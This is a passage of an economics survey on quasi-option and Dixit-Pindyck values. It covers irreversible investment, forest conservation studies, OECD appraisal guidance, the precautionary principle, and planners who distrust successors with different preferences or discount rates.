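In the published version of his paper, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) describes the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of preserving the land when the planner expects to learn, and quasi-option value as the value of the learning alone. The OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis now follows Traeger in treating the two values as distinct but related.

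A planner should wait if the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive and can follow the NPV rule if it is zero. A planner who uses quasi-option value needs Traeger's rule, which is to act now only if NPV exceeds QOV plus SOV. For the widget factory, that sum is $227 + $545, or about $773. This is more than the NPV of $600, so the firm should wait. A firm that left out SOV would compare $600 with $227 and build at once.

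*Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* concludes from this that quasi-option value has little practical use. On its own it can lead to the wrong decision, and adding SOV merely gives the value of a European call on the project. Quasi-option value also stays the same when the immediate benefits of acting change, as the table for the forest shows, while the Dixit-Pindyck value falls by as much as those benefits rise.

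That is a good reason to prefer the Dixit-Pindyck value for deciding when to build. But a planner who also wants to know why waiting is worthwhile needs the two parts separated. If most of the gain comes from postponing a cost, the case for waiting doesn't depend on anyone learning anything, whereas if most of it comes from QOV, the case fails when the expected news doesn't arrive. Traeger makes a similar argument for using QOV together with SOV.

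### What the comparison with a financial option assumes

The financial analogy lets analysts account for news that arrives continually, calculate how the threshold changes with volatility or interest rates, and use market prices. Pindyck assumed that some traded asset moves exactly in step with demand for the firm's product, so that the asset's price shows how investors value the risk. A copper mine may nearly meet this condition, but there is no traded asset whose price follows the value of a canyon to its visitors.

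A firm's right to wait is usually weaker than the legal right held by the owner of a share option. Pindyck attributes the firm's right to such things as patents, expertise, reputation and market position. McDonald and Siegel allowed for the possibility that a rival's innovation could suddenly make the opportunity worthless. A yearly chance of this has the same effect on the threshold as adding that percentage to the interest rate while leaving the project's expected growth unchanged. In the example where the threshold is twice the cost, a 4 percent yearly chance lowers it to about 1.6 times the cost. It also reduces the value of an option on a $100 million project with zero NPV from $25 million to about $18 million.

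Mason and Weeds explain that the option also has value because the investor can always limit losses by falling back on the payoff from not investing. A firm that never builds a widget factory keeps its money. But if a town has no power supply until someone builds a dam, not building can do harm. In the forest example, if leaving the land alone did 35 of damage in the first period that opening the mine would have prevented, waiting would be worth 15, less than the 20 from opening the mine.

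Finally, a single owner receives all the gains, bears all the losses and, unlike investors whose preferences shift over time, makes the later choice by the same standard as the first. If a company kept the mine's profits while the towns downstream bore the flood damage of 80, opening the mine at once would be worth 60 to the company and waiting only 50, because it would have no reason to care about news of floods. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* studies private developers whose projects damage the environment and similarly finds that they invest more than is best for society.

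### Rivals who can act first

When several firms could make the same investment, the value of each firm's option depends on what the others do. Suppose three firms can open the mine and the first to do so gets all of it. If they all wait for news, each has a one in three chance of an opportunity worth 50, which is worth about 17 on average. Opening the mine at once is worth 20, so each will try to be first rather than wait. They would do better to agree to wait and share the 50. With only two firms, waiting is worth 25 to each, so both may wait if each trusts the other to do so.

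The news in this example is as useful as before, since a planner who controlled the mine would still find a quasi-option value of 40. The companies lose that value because none of them can secure it by waiting on its own.

Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) studies this problem in a market where firms add capacity over time and each addition lowers the price for everyone. It finds that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so firms invest when NPV is very close to zero. Novy-Marx's *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (2009) gives formulas for the investment thresholds in such a market. Suppose a 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by 2 percent, and firms in a perfectly competitive industry would add capacity at price P. A monopolist waits for a price of 2P, because new capacity would lower the price of everything it already sells. Two equal firms invest at about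 1.33P, and by the same formula ten equal firms invest at about 1.05P.

Even perfectly competitive firms allow for bad news. They know that new capacity will stop the price from rising above P but that nothing will stop it from falling, so P must be high enough to make up for the bad years. Competition removes the extra profit from waiting, but a firm that ignored its rivals' future investment would still overestimate its NPV and invest too soon.

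Grenadier's result assumes that each firm commits at the start to a plan that responds to demand but not to what its rivals do. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that these plans are not an equilibrium if firms can react to each other, because any firm could gain by investing a little earlier and taking its rivals' opportunities. They found an equilibrium for firms that can react, in which the option to wait is worth nothing and every firm follows the NPV rule.

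Novy-Marx found other such outcomes in markets where demand grows or equipment wears out, so that firms always have future opportunities to compete for. A small firm can then invest just enough to make it unprofitable for a larger rival to invest early, and both may invest at the same thresholds as in Grenadier's model. Firms may even share a monopolist's profits if each can instantly punish any other that deviates. Novy-Marx doubts that this is realistic, since it requires every firm to see exactly what its rivals are doing. How far competition erodes the value of waiting therefore depends on what firms can observe and how they expect rivals to respond, as well as on the number of firms.

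Competition can also make firms wait longer to invest. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that can invest in competing research projects with uncertain results. In one kind of equilibrium, a firm invests before its rival and competition reduces the value of waiting. In the other, both firms wait longer than a single firm would, because neither wants to start a race.

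Delay can also be profitable when the second firm to enter has lower costs. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* models two firms with different entry costs for the leader and the follower. The leader has the whole market until the follower arrives, but the follower can learn from the leader's experience and avoid some of its mistakes. If this saves enough money, each firm waits for the other to go first, and both enter later than they should. In this form of dependent learning, one firm takes the irreversible action and the other gets much of the benefit of the resulting information.

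## Estimates for forests and use in public decisions

Economists have calculated quasi-option value for only a few real places, most of them forests. The estimates are often small compared with the value of the forest itself, but even a small value can change the decision when the options are otherwise nearly equal.

### How far learning changes the answer

The most detailed study is of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand. Albers, Fisher and Hanemann (1995), in *Valuation and Management of Tropical Forests*, divided the park and a small tract beside it into four plots. In their model, a planner can preserve each plot, allow small-scale shifting cultivation on it, or develop it as permanent farmland and eucalyptus plantations. Preserved land can later be converted to either of the other uses. Land under shifting cultivation can be converted only to development, and developed land stays developed.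 The planner chooses three times, 12 years apart.

Only the benefits of preservation are uncertain. They include tourism, forest products, erosion control and a steady water supply for nearby farms. In the good outcome, the park keeps a viable population of elephants, and in the bad one, it loses much of its tourism. At the start of each period, the planner learns which outcome has occurred.

Albers and colleagues compared this planner, who expects new information, with one who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the two planners make different choices for only one plot, the 1,043 square kilometres at the centre of the park. The first preserves it, while the second develops it, which halves the local parkland. Yet the option value behind this difference is only 1.6 percent of the land's total value.

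Such a small amount changed the decision because preserving the centre was worth nearly the same as developing it. Other assumptions mattered just as much. Both planners preserve the centre at a discount rate of zero, and neither preserves anything at 20 percent. The planner who ignores learning also preserves the centre if the eucalyptus plantations fail after two periods instead of lasting for three.

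Conrad (1997), in *On the option value of old-growth forest*, studied the Headwaters Forest, a privately owned stand of redwoods in northern California. Felling it would yield timber worth $550 million. While it stands, it provides recreation, wildlife habitat and flood control. The yearly value of these amenities grows by 5 percent on average, with a volatility of 10 percent. At a discount rate of 6 percent, preserving the forest permanently is worth 100 times this year's amenity value, so under the NPV rule a planner would cut if this year's amenity value were below $5.5 million.

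A planner who leaves the trees standing can watch how the amenity value changes and still cut them later, so the forest is worth keeping at a lower amenity value than the NPV rule requires. Mäler gives Conrad's threshold as $5.008 million a year, about 9 percent below the NPV threshold. The first row of the table shows Conrad's case, and the other rows apply the same formula to slower growth. All thresholds are in millions of dollars a year.

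| Growth in amenity value | NPV rule | With learning, 10% volatility | With learning, 20% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 4% | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 3% | 16.5 | 14.4 | 11.0 |

Reducing the growth rate by one percentage point nearly doubles the threshold, a far larger effect than that of learning. If the growth rate is 6 percent or more, the planner should never cut, because the value of preservation has no limit. As in the Hells Canyon study, the result depends largely on the growth forecast. Forsyth (2000) examined a different forecast for Headwaters, in which amenity value follows a logistic process, so its growth slows as it approaches a ceiling. Preservation is then worth less than if the initial growth rate continued forever.

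Reed, in *The decision to conserve or harvest old-growth forest*, allowed timber revenues to vary as well and included the risk that fire or pests destroy the forest. The planner cuts only if the ratio of the timber's value to the expected amenity benefits lost by felling exceeds a critical level. That level is 1 under the net present value (NPV) rule and about 1.1 in Conrad's main case.

Bulte, Joenje and Jansen (2000), in *Is there too much or too little natural forest*, provided an economic benchmark for judging whether people were clearing too much forest in Costa Rica's Atlantic Zone. Bulte, van Soest and colleagues (2002), in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, studied how much forest the country should keep when nonuse benefits, such as the value people place on a forest they will never visit, are uncertain but rising. Uncertainty substantially strengthened the case for conservation,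 but it mattered less than either the upward trend in benefits or payments from other countries for the benefits they receive. Without those payments, more clearing might still be justified.

In these models, clearing land does not affect how uncertain the remaining forest's value is. Leroux, Martin and Goeschl (2009) allow for such an effect in *Optimal conservation, extinction debt, and the augmented quasi-option value*, where extinction debt means the future loss of species that past clearing has already doomed. Using figures for Costa Rica, they found an additional quasi-option value whose size depends on how strongly clearing affects this uncertainty.

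### Where the probabilities came from

Albers and colleagues assumed that the good outcome has a 50 percent chance in the second period and a 25 percent chance in the third, because the elephants might die out and the AIDS epidemic might deter tourists. They described this as a plausible scenario and the whole study as an illustration. In one variation, the planner also learned more about the third period from the second period's outcome. This raised the option value by 8 percent but did not change the best plan.

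To get their $328 million option value for the wild corn, Fisher and Hanemann also assumed a 25 percent chance that the new perennial variety would be cheaper than existing corn. They started from published estimates of American supply and demand, on which farmers begin to supply corn at about $1.97 a bushel. For the perennial, they treated every starting price between $1.25 and about $4.13 as equally likely, choosing the upper limit to produce the 25 percent chance. With their other assumptions unchanged, a 12.5 percent chance would reduce the option value to about $183 million, and a 5 percent chance would reduce it to about $97 million. They admitted to "cheating", since botanists had already found the plant, and suggested reading the $328 million as the option value in 1976, a year before the discovery.

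Conrad estimated the growth and volatility of amenity value from the number of visits to nearby Redwood National Park between 1976 and 1995. This assumes that amenity value changes in proportion to visits, although the value of habitat and flood control need not. The record is also short. With a volatility of 10 percent, twenty years of data leave a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points on the growth rate, so they can hardly distinguish a forest worth felling from one that a planner should never fell.

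None of these three studies estimated how likely the planner was to learn. In the Thai and corn examples, the planner is certain to discover the true benefits before choosing again, and in Conrad's study the planner can observe the current amenity value at any time. Real monitoring is less reliable, which is a reason to think the estimates are too high. Albers and colleagues thought their estimate was too low because it left out what the forest might be worth to the rest of the world for its biodiversity and its effect on the climate.

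Surveys of the public have produced much larger figures. The OECD describes a 2008 study by Corrigan, Kling and Zhao of plans to clean up Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to the cleanup now instead of waiting a year to learn more about its value to them. This compensation was more than 75 percent of the total amount people would pay for the cleanup. The sample had only 158 people, and the result concerns what each of them expected to learn about one purchase. The figure is not comparable with the 1.6 percent for Khao Yai, which is a share of the value of all the land.

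### What official guidance asks for

In its manual on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD tells appraisers to consider waiting and choosing later, in addition to the usual options of developing land now or preserving it forever. Its worked example is a forest that could become farmland. The benefits of farming are known, but the forest's value may turn out to be high or low. If the value is high, preserving the forest is worth 320 and developing it 140, so an appraiser who has waited preserves it. If the value is low, preserving is worth only 60 and developing is still worth 140, so the appraiser develops it. Waiting is worth 232 on average, more than committing to either use today.

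This rule gives the right decision, but the manual's formula for quasi-option value subtracts the value of the better of the two immediate commitments from the value of waiting, instead of subtracting W_0 from W_L. The manual's formula therefore gives the Dixit-Pindyck value whenever waiting is best. The manual distinguishes the two concepts at the start but calls them the same at the end.

The difference can lead an appraiser to the wrong decision. In the earlier mining example with a first-period yield of 35, the OECD's formula gives 5, while quasi-option value is 40. An appraiser who used the 5 in Traeger's rule would add a simple option value of 10, compare the total of 15 with an NPV of 45, and open the mine, even though waiting would be worth 5 more. The appraiser can avoid this mistake by comparing the plans directly, without calculating quasi-option value separately. The OECD agrees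 that quasi-option value is not a component of a forest's value.

The OECD acknowledges that environmental examples are limited, and those it cites are academic studies, not appraisals by government agencies. There is little sign that agencies routinely calculate quasi-option value. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that American law requires officials to consider option value when they assess damage to natural resources. But this option value is closer to Weisbrod's concept, which is what people would pay to be able to use a place later.

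American law also protects the chance to learn without putting a price on it. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects, including any irreversible commitment of resources, before they go ahead, but they need not change the project in response to the findings. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that a court deciding whether to halt a project should consider the risk created by starting it without a proper study. Officials are less likely to abandon a project once it is nearly complete, so a late study may not affect their decision, whereas an injunction keeps the forest standing until the study is done.

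Courts do not grant such injunctions automatically. In 1987, the Supreme Court rejected a general presumption of irreparable harm in environmental cases. Halting a project can also do damage. In an earlier case, opponents of a logging road wanted to stop work that would have let loggers remove diseased trees before the infection spread.

### Two meanings of irreversible harm

Any such rule depends on what counts as irreversible. Sunstein accepts a point some of Fisher's colleagues made in the 1970s, that every loss is irreversible in one sense. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis can never spend that afternoon working. If the government delays drilling in Alaska for five years, nobody can use the oil during those years. Almost any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. Permanence alone is also no reason for caution, since some permanent losses, such as that of a wisdom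 tooth, matter little.

Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm have two ideas in mind. One is the economists' idea of lost flexibility, which underlies quasi-option value. The other, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something distinctive, such as a species, that has no real substitute. People can limit what they would pay to save a species without regarding it as interchangeable with the money.

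A loss can be irreversible because it reduces flexibility or because it destroys something irreplaceable, and either can happen without the other. A firm that builds a widget factory gives up flexibility but destroys nothing unique. If people already knew everything they would ever know about a species, its quasi-option value would be zero, but its extinction would still destroy something irreplaceable. Sunstein thinks the idea of lost flexibility fits climate change better, while the idea of irreplaceable loss fits extinction better.

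Only the first idea provides a way to calculate how much extra to spend on caution. Sunstein accepts that governments must make trade-offs, and so put at least an implicit price on a species, but he wants them to properly understand what they would lose. Krutilla had already brought part of the second idea into cost-benefit analysis by arguing that a canyon without substitutes would gain value as people became richer. This kind of loss can therefore raise the estimated cost of a dam even when nobody expects to learn anything.

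### What this means for the precautionary principle

Several versions of the precautionary principle refer to irreversible harm. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to delay cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The UN climate convention and a San Francisco ordinance contain similar wording.

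If every permanent loss counted, the principle would apply to protective measures as well as to the harm they prevent. A country that closes coal plants may build nuclear ones, which carry their own risk of irreversible harm, and it cannot recover the money it spends on the switch. Sunstein concludes that a rule against irreversible harm may forbid the measures it seems to require.

Another difficulty is that, under the theory of quasi-option value, uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone protection. Both lakes in the earlier example face a threat of irreversible damage, but the authority should act immediately only at the first. The prospect of new information strengthens the case for treating the first lake's sewage now, but is a reason to delay building a plant at the second.

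A defender can reply that the Rio version rules out only one excuse for delay, and only when the measure is cost-effective. If waiting is worth more than building the plant, building now is not cost-effective, so the principle does not require it. This reading is fair and answers the charge that the principle forbids everything. But the authority must still do the same calculation as before, and the principle then mainly prevents officials from treating uncertain harm as zero.

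Richard Posner, an American judge, argued that moderate cuts in emissions now create an option to slow or stop climate change later at a lower cost. Sunstein replied that spending on those cuts is also irreversible and should be counted, but he still judged that the likely losses from warming justified investing more in cutting emissions.

The defender can also point out that officials often do not know whether they will be able to reverse a harm. Mäler shows that a planner who doesn't know this should develop less than if the harm were certainly reversible, and less still as the chance of irreversibility rises, even if no new information will arrive. This result supports some extra caution, but it does not justify treating a harm that may be irreversible as if it certainly were. The proof also does not include spending on protection that cannot be recovered.

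Finally, a firm rule can be useful because it removes flexibility. Sunstein notes that governments may want to bind themselves against interest groups or their own short-sightedness, although a binding rule can also lock in a mistake. Suppose the possible loss from the mine is 120 instead of 80, and the mining company will persuade later officials to open it whatever the news. Leaving the choice to them is worth minus 10 on average, while a permanent ban is worth zero. A planner who controlled the later choice would still value waiting at 50.

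## Models in which someone else decides later

In the last example, a permanent ban was worth more than an open choice because the mining company would influence the officials who made the choice. The 1974 proof that quasi-option value is never negative doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the later decision-maker knows what the mine will be worth, wants what the planner wants and can act.

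Fisher and Hanemann build these conditions into their three-period model of lake pollution. They do this by working backwards from the last period and finding the authority's best action for every possible history, so in effect the same planner decides in all three periods.

Mines and dams often outlast the governments that approve them, so the later decision-maker is usually a successor. If the successor shares the planner's aims and knows more, the theory still applies unchanged, and waiting in the forest example is still worth 50. But the planner may not know what the successor will value, or may expect the successor to choose badly by the planner's standards.

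### When a change of values counts as learning

Whether a successor with different values chooses badly depends on whose values the planner means to serve. Suppose the only uncertainty in the forest example is how much the next generation will care about the trees. Opening the mine will be worth 100 to them if they care little and −80 if they treasure the forest, and the two cases are equally likely. The next generation will decide for itself.

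A planner who wants whatever the successors turn out to want faces the original problem, in which waiting is worth 50 and developing now is worth 20. Another planner thinks that replacing the forest with a mine is a net loss of 80, whatever anyone later feels about it. For this planner, developing now is worth minus 70, and waiting is worth minus 40 because there is an even chance that the successors will open the mine. A permanent ban, worth zero, is best. Both planners expect the successors to behave the same way, but the first would regard opening the mine as an informed choice and the second as a mistake.

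Most people would probably accept some changes in values and reject others. If botanists discover that a native plant has medical uses, people will value the forest more because they know more about it. Officials who approve the mine in return for campaign money have learned nothing about the forest. One reasonable test for accepting a change is whether the same reason would have changed the planner's own mind.

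The test is harder to apply when the irreversible action changes what people want. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, note that later generations may live in a more artificial world and like it. People who grow up without forests may not miss them. By their standard the mine did little harm, but a planner who opened it for that reason could justify almost any loss people get used to. Economic models usually take each generation's preferences as given, so a planner cannot use them to decide which changes in preferences to respect.

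### Flexibility when future tastes are unknown

Before Arrow, Fisher and Henry wrote, economists had already studied how people choose when they don't know their future tastes. Koopmans's *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962, published 1964) treats a decision today as a choice among sets of later opportunities. Someone who doesn't yet know what they will want has a reason to prefer a larger set.

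Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, made the idea exact. A diner who books a restaurant today chooses a menu, and chooses a dish from it later. If the diner already knew their tastes, a menu would be worth only as much as its best dish. Kreps studied people who may strictly prefer a menu of fish and steak to a menu of either alone. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and that if extra dishes add nothing to a menu, they add nothing to a longer one either. Such a person chooses as if the value of a menu M were

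V(M) = Σ max U(x, s)

Here s is a possible future taste, U(x, s) is what option x is worth to someone with that taste, and max gives the value of the best option on the menu. The sum runs over all possible tastes, and U already includes their likelihoods.

In the forest example, a menu containing only "develop later" is worth 10, and one containing only "preserve" is worth zero. A menu with both is worth 50, which is 40 more than the better single option. This difference is the quasi-option value. The calculation is the same whether s describes floods or tastes.

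Kreps's result is about behaviour, and people can want flexibility without having estimated anything. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* finds that someone who follows the rule of leaving options open whenever in doubt will prefer flexibility if they are even slightly indecisive. An official's wish to keep options open is therefore weak evidence that waiting has a high value.

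Kreps's formula also cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strongly the person would feel it. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) solved part of this problem by using a richer class of menus to identify a unique set of possible future tastes. *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (Sadowski and Krishna, 2014) extended the approach to repeated choices. In its model, a stronger preference for flexibility corresponds to more widely spread beliefs about future tastes, much as better information spreads out the beliefs of Epstein's planner.

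Assuming that a longer menu is never worse means trusting whoever will choose from it. Someone on a diet may not trust themselves to refuse dessert, and so may prefer a restaurant that serves none. Dekel and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption and allowed a person to prefer commitment, in the form of a shorter menu, in some contingencies.

### Later generations who may care more or less

Beltratti and his co-authors asked how much of an irreplaceable resource people should use now if later generations may value it differently. In their basic model, a society consumes a fixed stock, such as oil, and gets satisfaction u(c) from consuming at rate c. Each extra unit adds less satisfaction than the one before. At an unknown date, preferences change once and for all. Satisfaction from any given amount then rises to (1 + α)u(c) with probability q or falls to (1 − β)u(c) otherwise. The average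 multiplier is

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

Let W(S) be the most satisfaction that a remaining stock S could provide if preferences never changed. When preferences do change, the multiplier applies equally to all later consumption, so the expected value of the stock becomes ΓW(S). If Γ is 1, which Beltratti and colleagues call symmetric uncertainty, the expected value is still W(S), so the planner faces the same problem as if preferences were fixed and should use up the resource at the same rate.

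For example, suppose two generations share 100 barrels of oil, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, and the planner does not discount. Each generation should use 50 barrels. Now suppose the second generation's satisfaction has a one-in-three chance of being doubled and will otherwise be halved. The average multiplier is 1, so the first generation should still use 50. If the two cases are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1.25, and the first generation should use only about 44.

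Beltratti and colleagues explain this result by noting that their planner, though averse to risk in consumption, is neutral about how strong later preferences will be, because expected satisfaction is a simple average over the possible multipliers. Quasi-option value offers another explanation. A generation that inherits oil will use it at the same rate whether its multiplier is high or low, because the multiplier affects every later year equally. News about the multiplier would not change any later choice, so the news has no quasi-option value.

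If the planner knows when preferences will change but not in which direction, initial consumption depends on the same average. When Γ is above 1, consumption starts lower than it otherwise would, and when Γ is below 1, it starts higher.

A forest is different because people value it while it stands. In a second version of the model, satisfaction is u(c) + v(S), and the change in preferences multiplies only v, the value of the remaining stock. Without any such change, the planner stops using up the stock when

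v′(S) / i = u′(0)

where i is the discount rate. The left-hand side is what the last unit is worth if everyone enjoys it forever, and the right-hand side is what it is worth to consume it. A society that values the stock more will stop sooner and keep more of it.

News about preferences can now affect later choices. Suppose felling a hectare is always worth $1 million and the discount rate is 4 percent. With fixed preferences, a planner should preserve any hectare that provides at least $40,000 of benefits a year. Now suppose there is a 4 percent chance each year that this benefit will permanently double or vanish, with equal probability. The expected benefit doesn't change, but the planner should preserve hectares that provide as little as $30,000 a year. If the benefit vanishes, people can still fell the trees and get $1 million. If it doubles, a hectare preserved at $30,000 a year will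 be worth $1.5 million.

The case for conservation is strongest in this example because felling many hectares at once is as profitable per hectare as felling a few. Beltratti and colleagues instead assume that consumption brings diminishing benefits, so a generation that stopped caring about the forest would want to spread the felling over many years. A planner who expects this may start early. Beltratti and colleagues prove that the stock preserved before preferences change can be larger or smaller than it would be under fixed preferences, and that it is smaller if stronger preferences are unlikely. They also suggest, without proof, that there is a reason to keep more of the stock, because people could still consume it at an unchanged value if the value of preserving it fell.

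They conclude that conservation has a positive option value only if people expect later generations to care more on average. That follows for oil, but a forest can be worth keeping even when the average stays the same.

Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, showed that expecting greener successors may not favour conservation either. The earlier model added the value of the environment to that of consumption. In the 2004 model, consumption matters more to people when the environment is in poor condition, and the environment renews itself. If the planner knows when preferences will change, the best plan stays close to the ordinary one until shortly before that date. If the planner doesn't know the date, a society with poor growth prospects and a damaged environment should tend to conserve more while it waits. One with good prospects may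 do better to consume heavily first, as insurance against later deprivation. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert suggest that this could explain how many rich countries have responded to global warming. It would justify the response only if those countries' preferences have the form that the model assumes.

### A successor who makes mistakes

In all these models, the planner accepts whatever later generations turn out to want. Suppose instead that the forest planner knows what the right choice would be after each kind of news but doubts that the successor will make it. After bad news, the successor opens the mine anyway with probability r. Waiting is then worth

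½(100) − ½(80r) = 50 − 40r

Developing now is still worth 20, because it leaves the successor nothing to decide. The planner should therefore wait only if r is below 0.75. If the successor also leaves the mine closed after good news with probability s, waiting is worth

50(1 − s) − 40r

In the examples in the next table, W_0 is 10, and quasi-option value (QOV) is the value of leaving the choice to the successor minus W_0.

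| Successor | r | s | Value of waiting | QOV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the news | 0 | 0 | 50 | 40 | Wait |
| Is wrong one time in five | 0.2 | 0.2 | 32 | 22 | Wait |
| Opens the mine after half of all bad news | 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 20 | Wait |
| Always opens the mine | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Develop now |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | −5 | Develop now |
| Never opens the mine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −10 | Develop now |

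The error rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real forest. They can represent bad motives, bad judgement or lack of power. The result is the same whether a successor takes a bribe, misreads a flood report or loses a court case against the mining company.

The successor who is wrong one time in five is worth as much as the survey in the earlier example that was right 80 percent of the time. If the survey were no better than a coin toss, the planner could ignore it and open the mine later for an expected 10. Leaving the choice to a successor who tosses a coin is worth only 5, because the planner must accept the result. Quasi-option value can therefore be negative. In that case, the planner would do better to fix the later use of the land today, without any news, than to leave the choice to a successor who has the news and may misuse it.

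The probability r describes what the successor does after bad news, which may be quite different from their general reliability. A flood agency that works well in ordinary years may fail in a crisis. It is also disputed whether bad futures tend to contain good decision-makers.

### Successors who discount differently

Economists have mostly studied unreliable successors through impatience, where the successor is the same person at a later date. Many people would choose two apples in 101 days over one in 100 days, but one apple today over two tomorrow. After 100 days, such a person will want to take one apple immediately instead of waiting another day for two. Economists call these preferences time-inconsistent.

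*Investment under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Grenadier and Wang 2005, published 2007) models an entrepreneur with time-inconsistent preferences as a series of selves. Each self is in charge for a random length of time and gives only partial weight to payoffs received after the next self takes over. A naive entrepreneur wrongly expects later selves to follow the current plan, while a sophisticated one knows that they will make their own plans and cannot be bound to the current one.

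In the earlier example, with volatility of 20 percent and interest and payout rates of 4 percent, a firm should wait until the project's value reaches twice its cost. If a new self takes over every 29 years on average, and each self gives half weight to what happens after it is replaced, Grenadier and Wang's formulas give these thresholds, as multiples of the cost. The project's value is calculated without this half weighting.

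| Entrepreneur | Project pays a lump sum | Project pays a continuing income |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Naive | 1.80 | 2.51 |
| Sophisticated | 1.80 | 2.50 |

When the project pays a lump sum, the current self gets full value only by investing before the next self arrives, so both inconsistent types invest early. The sophisticated type always invests slightly earlier than the naive type because it also expects later selves to choose badly. If a new self arrives every five years on average, the thresholds fall to 1.53 for the naive type and 1.50 for the sophisticated.

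When the project pays a continuing income, the current self bears the whole cost but later selves receive much of the income, so both types wait longer than a time-consistent entrepreneur. Grenadier and Wang compare property developers who build offices to sell, and so may build too early, with those who keep the offices and collect rent. Distrust of later selves can therefore hasten or delay an irreversible action, depending on who pays and when the benefits arrive.

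Financial markets can remove the effect of time-inconsistent preferences on when people invest. *Time (in)consistency and real options* (Schosser, 2016) shows that this happens if people can borrow and lend freely, or if they can trade assets that reproduce the project's payoff. They can then judge the project by its market value and use loans to adjust when they consume. This seriously limits how far the effect applies to business investment, but no one can trade a forest's value to later visitors.

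Di Corato (2011), in *Optimal Conservation Policy Under Imperfect Intergenerational Altruism*, applies the same method to a forest. Three generations control it in turn, and the last keeps control permanently. Whichever generation fells the trees keeps all the revenue, while later generations lose the forest's amenities. Each generation weights later generations' welfare between zero and one, relative to its own. With a weight of one, the model reduces to the standard real-options rule. With a lower weight, a naive generation fells the forest at a higher amenity value, and so sooner on average. A sophisticated first generation fells it sooner still.

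Di Corato does not put numbers on these effects, but the formulas work with Conrad's figures for the Headwaters Forest. Suppose generations last 25 years on average and give later ones half weight. The amenity value below which each planner should fell the forest, in millions of dollars a year, is then

| Planner | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Gives later generations full weight | 5.0 |
| Gives half weight, naive | 8.4 |
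| Gives half weight, sophisticated | 8.5 |

Learning lowered Conrad's threshold from 5.5 to 5.0, so the effect of caring less about later generations is several times larger. Most of that effect comes from counting fewer of the forest's benefits, not from learning or distrust. A generation that gave half weight to later ones and could decide only once would fell the forest at 9.2. Knowing that successors will deviate from the current plan raises the threshold by only about 0.1. These models are therefore better evidence that selfishness leads to early felling than that distrust does.

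The weight can also represent electoral politics, as when Di Corato considers a governing party that cares less about what happens when its rivals are in power. A party with an even chance of winning the next election and no concern for welfare under its rivals would give the future half weight. If governments last five years on average, a naive government would fell Headwaters at $9.75 million a year.

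Di Corato concludes that all generations would be better off under the policy that gives full weight to later ones, but that they cannot reach it without a way to commit. Whether they would be better off depends on how one measures their welfare. Grenadier and Wang point out that economists have no agreed measure for people with time-inconsistent preferences, because a person's selves at different times rank the same plans differently.

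### Commitment and the case against distrust

A planner who trusts the successor never gains by removing an option, but one who expects mistakes may. Suppose the successor in the forest example will decide by tossing a coin. Waiting is then worth 5, a permanent ban zero and opening the mine at once 20, so the planner does better by opening it at once than by waiting. If the planner could impose a rule that the mine opens only after good news, it would be worth the full 50, because it would keep the value of learning and remove only the successor's discretion. The rule works only if outsiders can check the news and someone enforces the rule after the planner has gone.

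If no such rule is possible, the planner should open the mine. Distrust can therefore favour the action that quasi-option value usually counts against. It can also make extra opportunities harmful. *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (2016), by David Freeman (not the Freeman in the 1980s dispute), studies people who must finish a task and can bind themselves only by finishing it. It shows that an additional chance to do the task can make a sophisticated person do it earlier and a naive person do it later, even if neither uses that chance. The sophisticated person acts early to prevent a worse delay.

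One objection to acting on distrust is that a planner can lose more from mistaken distrust than from mistaken trust. A planner who believes that the successor will always open the mine develops now and expects 20. If the successor would have followed the news, the planner has given up 30. A planner who wrongly trusts a successor who always opens the mine gets 10 instead of 20, a loss of 10. If the successor never opens the mine, the loss is 20. These figures are particular to the forest, but a planner considering an irreversible action should make the same comparison.

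The planner will also have trouble estimating r, because the successor will know things the planner does not. Suppose hydrologists confirm that the forest had protected the towns from floods, but the successor opens the mine because engineers have since built barriers that protect the towns without the trees. The planner's list of possible news left out the barriers, so the planner would count this decision as an error, and a rule based on the list would have kept the mine closed for no good reason.

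Di Corato, citing earlier work by Ralph Winkler, raises two further objections to commitment between generations. Commitment would make the present generation a dictator over later ones, and the present generation would have only limited control over what later generations did. A later parliament could repeal a ban on mining, for example. A planner who wants to be certain of binding successors may therefore have to use an irreversible action, such as clearing an old forest that no parliament could restore quickly, even when a reversible law would do less harm.

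Successors can also apply the same reasoning to their own successors. In Di Corato's model, the sophisticated first generation hurries most because it expects the second to hurry too. If every generation acted early to stop the next from making a mistake, none would wait for information that might prevent mistakes.

Finally, planners change their own minds, as Krutilla did between 1958 and 1967 about whether to count the appeal of wild country. If he had distrusted his later judgement and been able to bind himself to the earlier method, he would have prevented the change of view that led to the Hells Canyon study.

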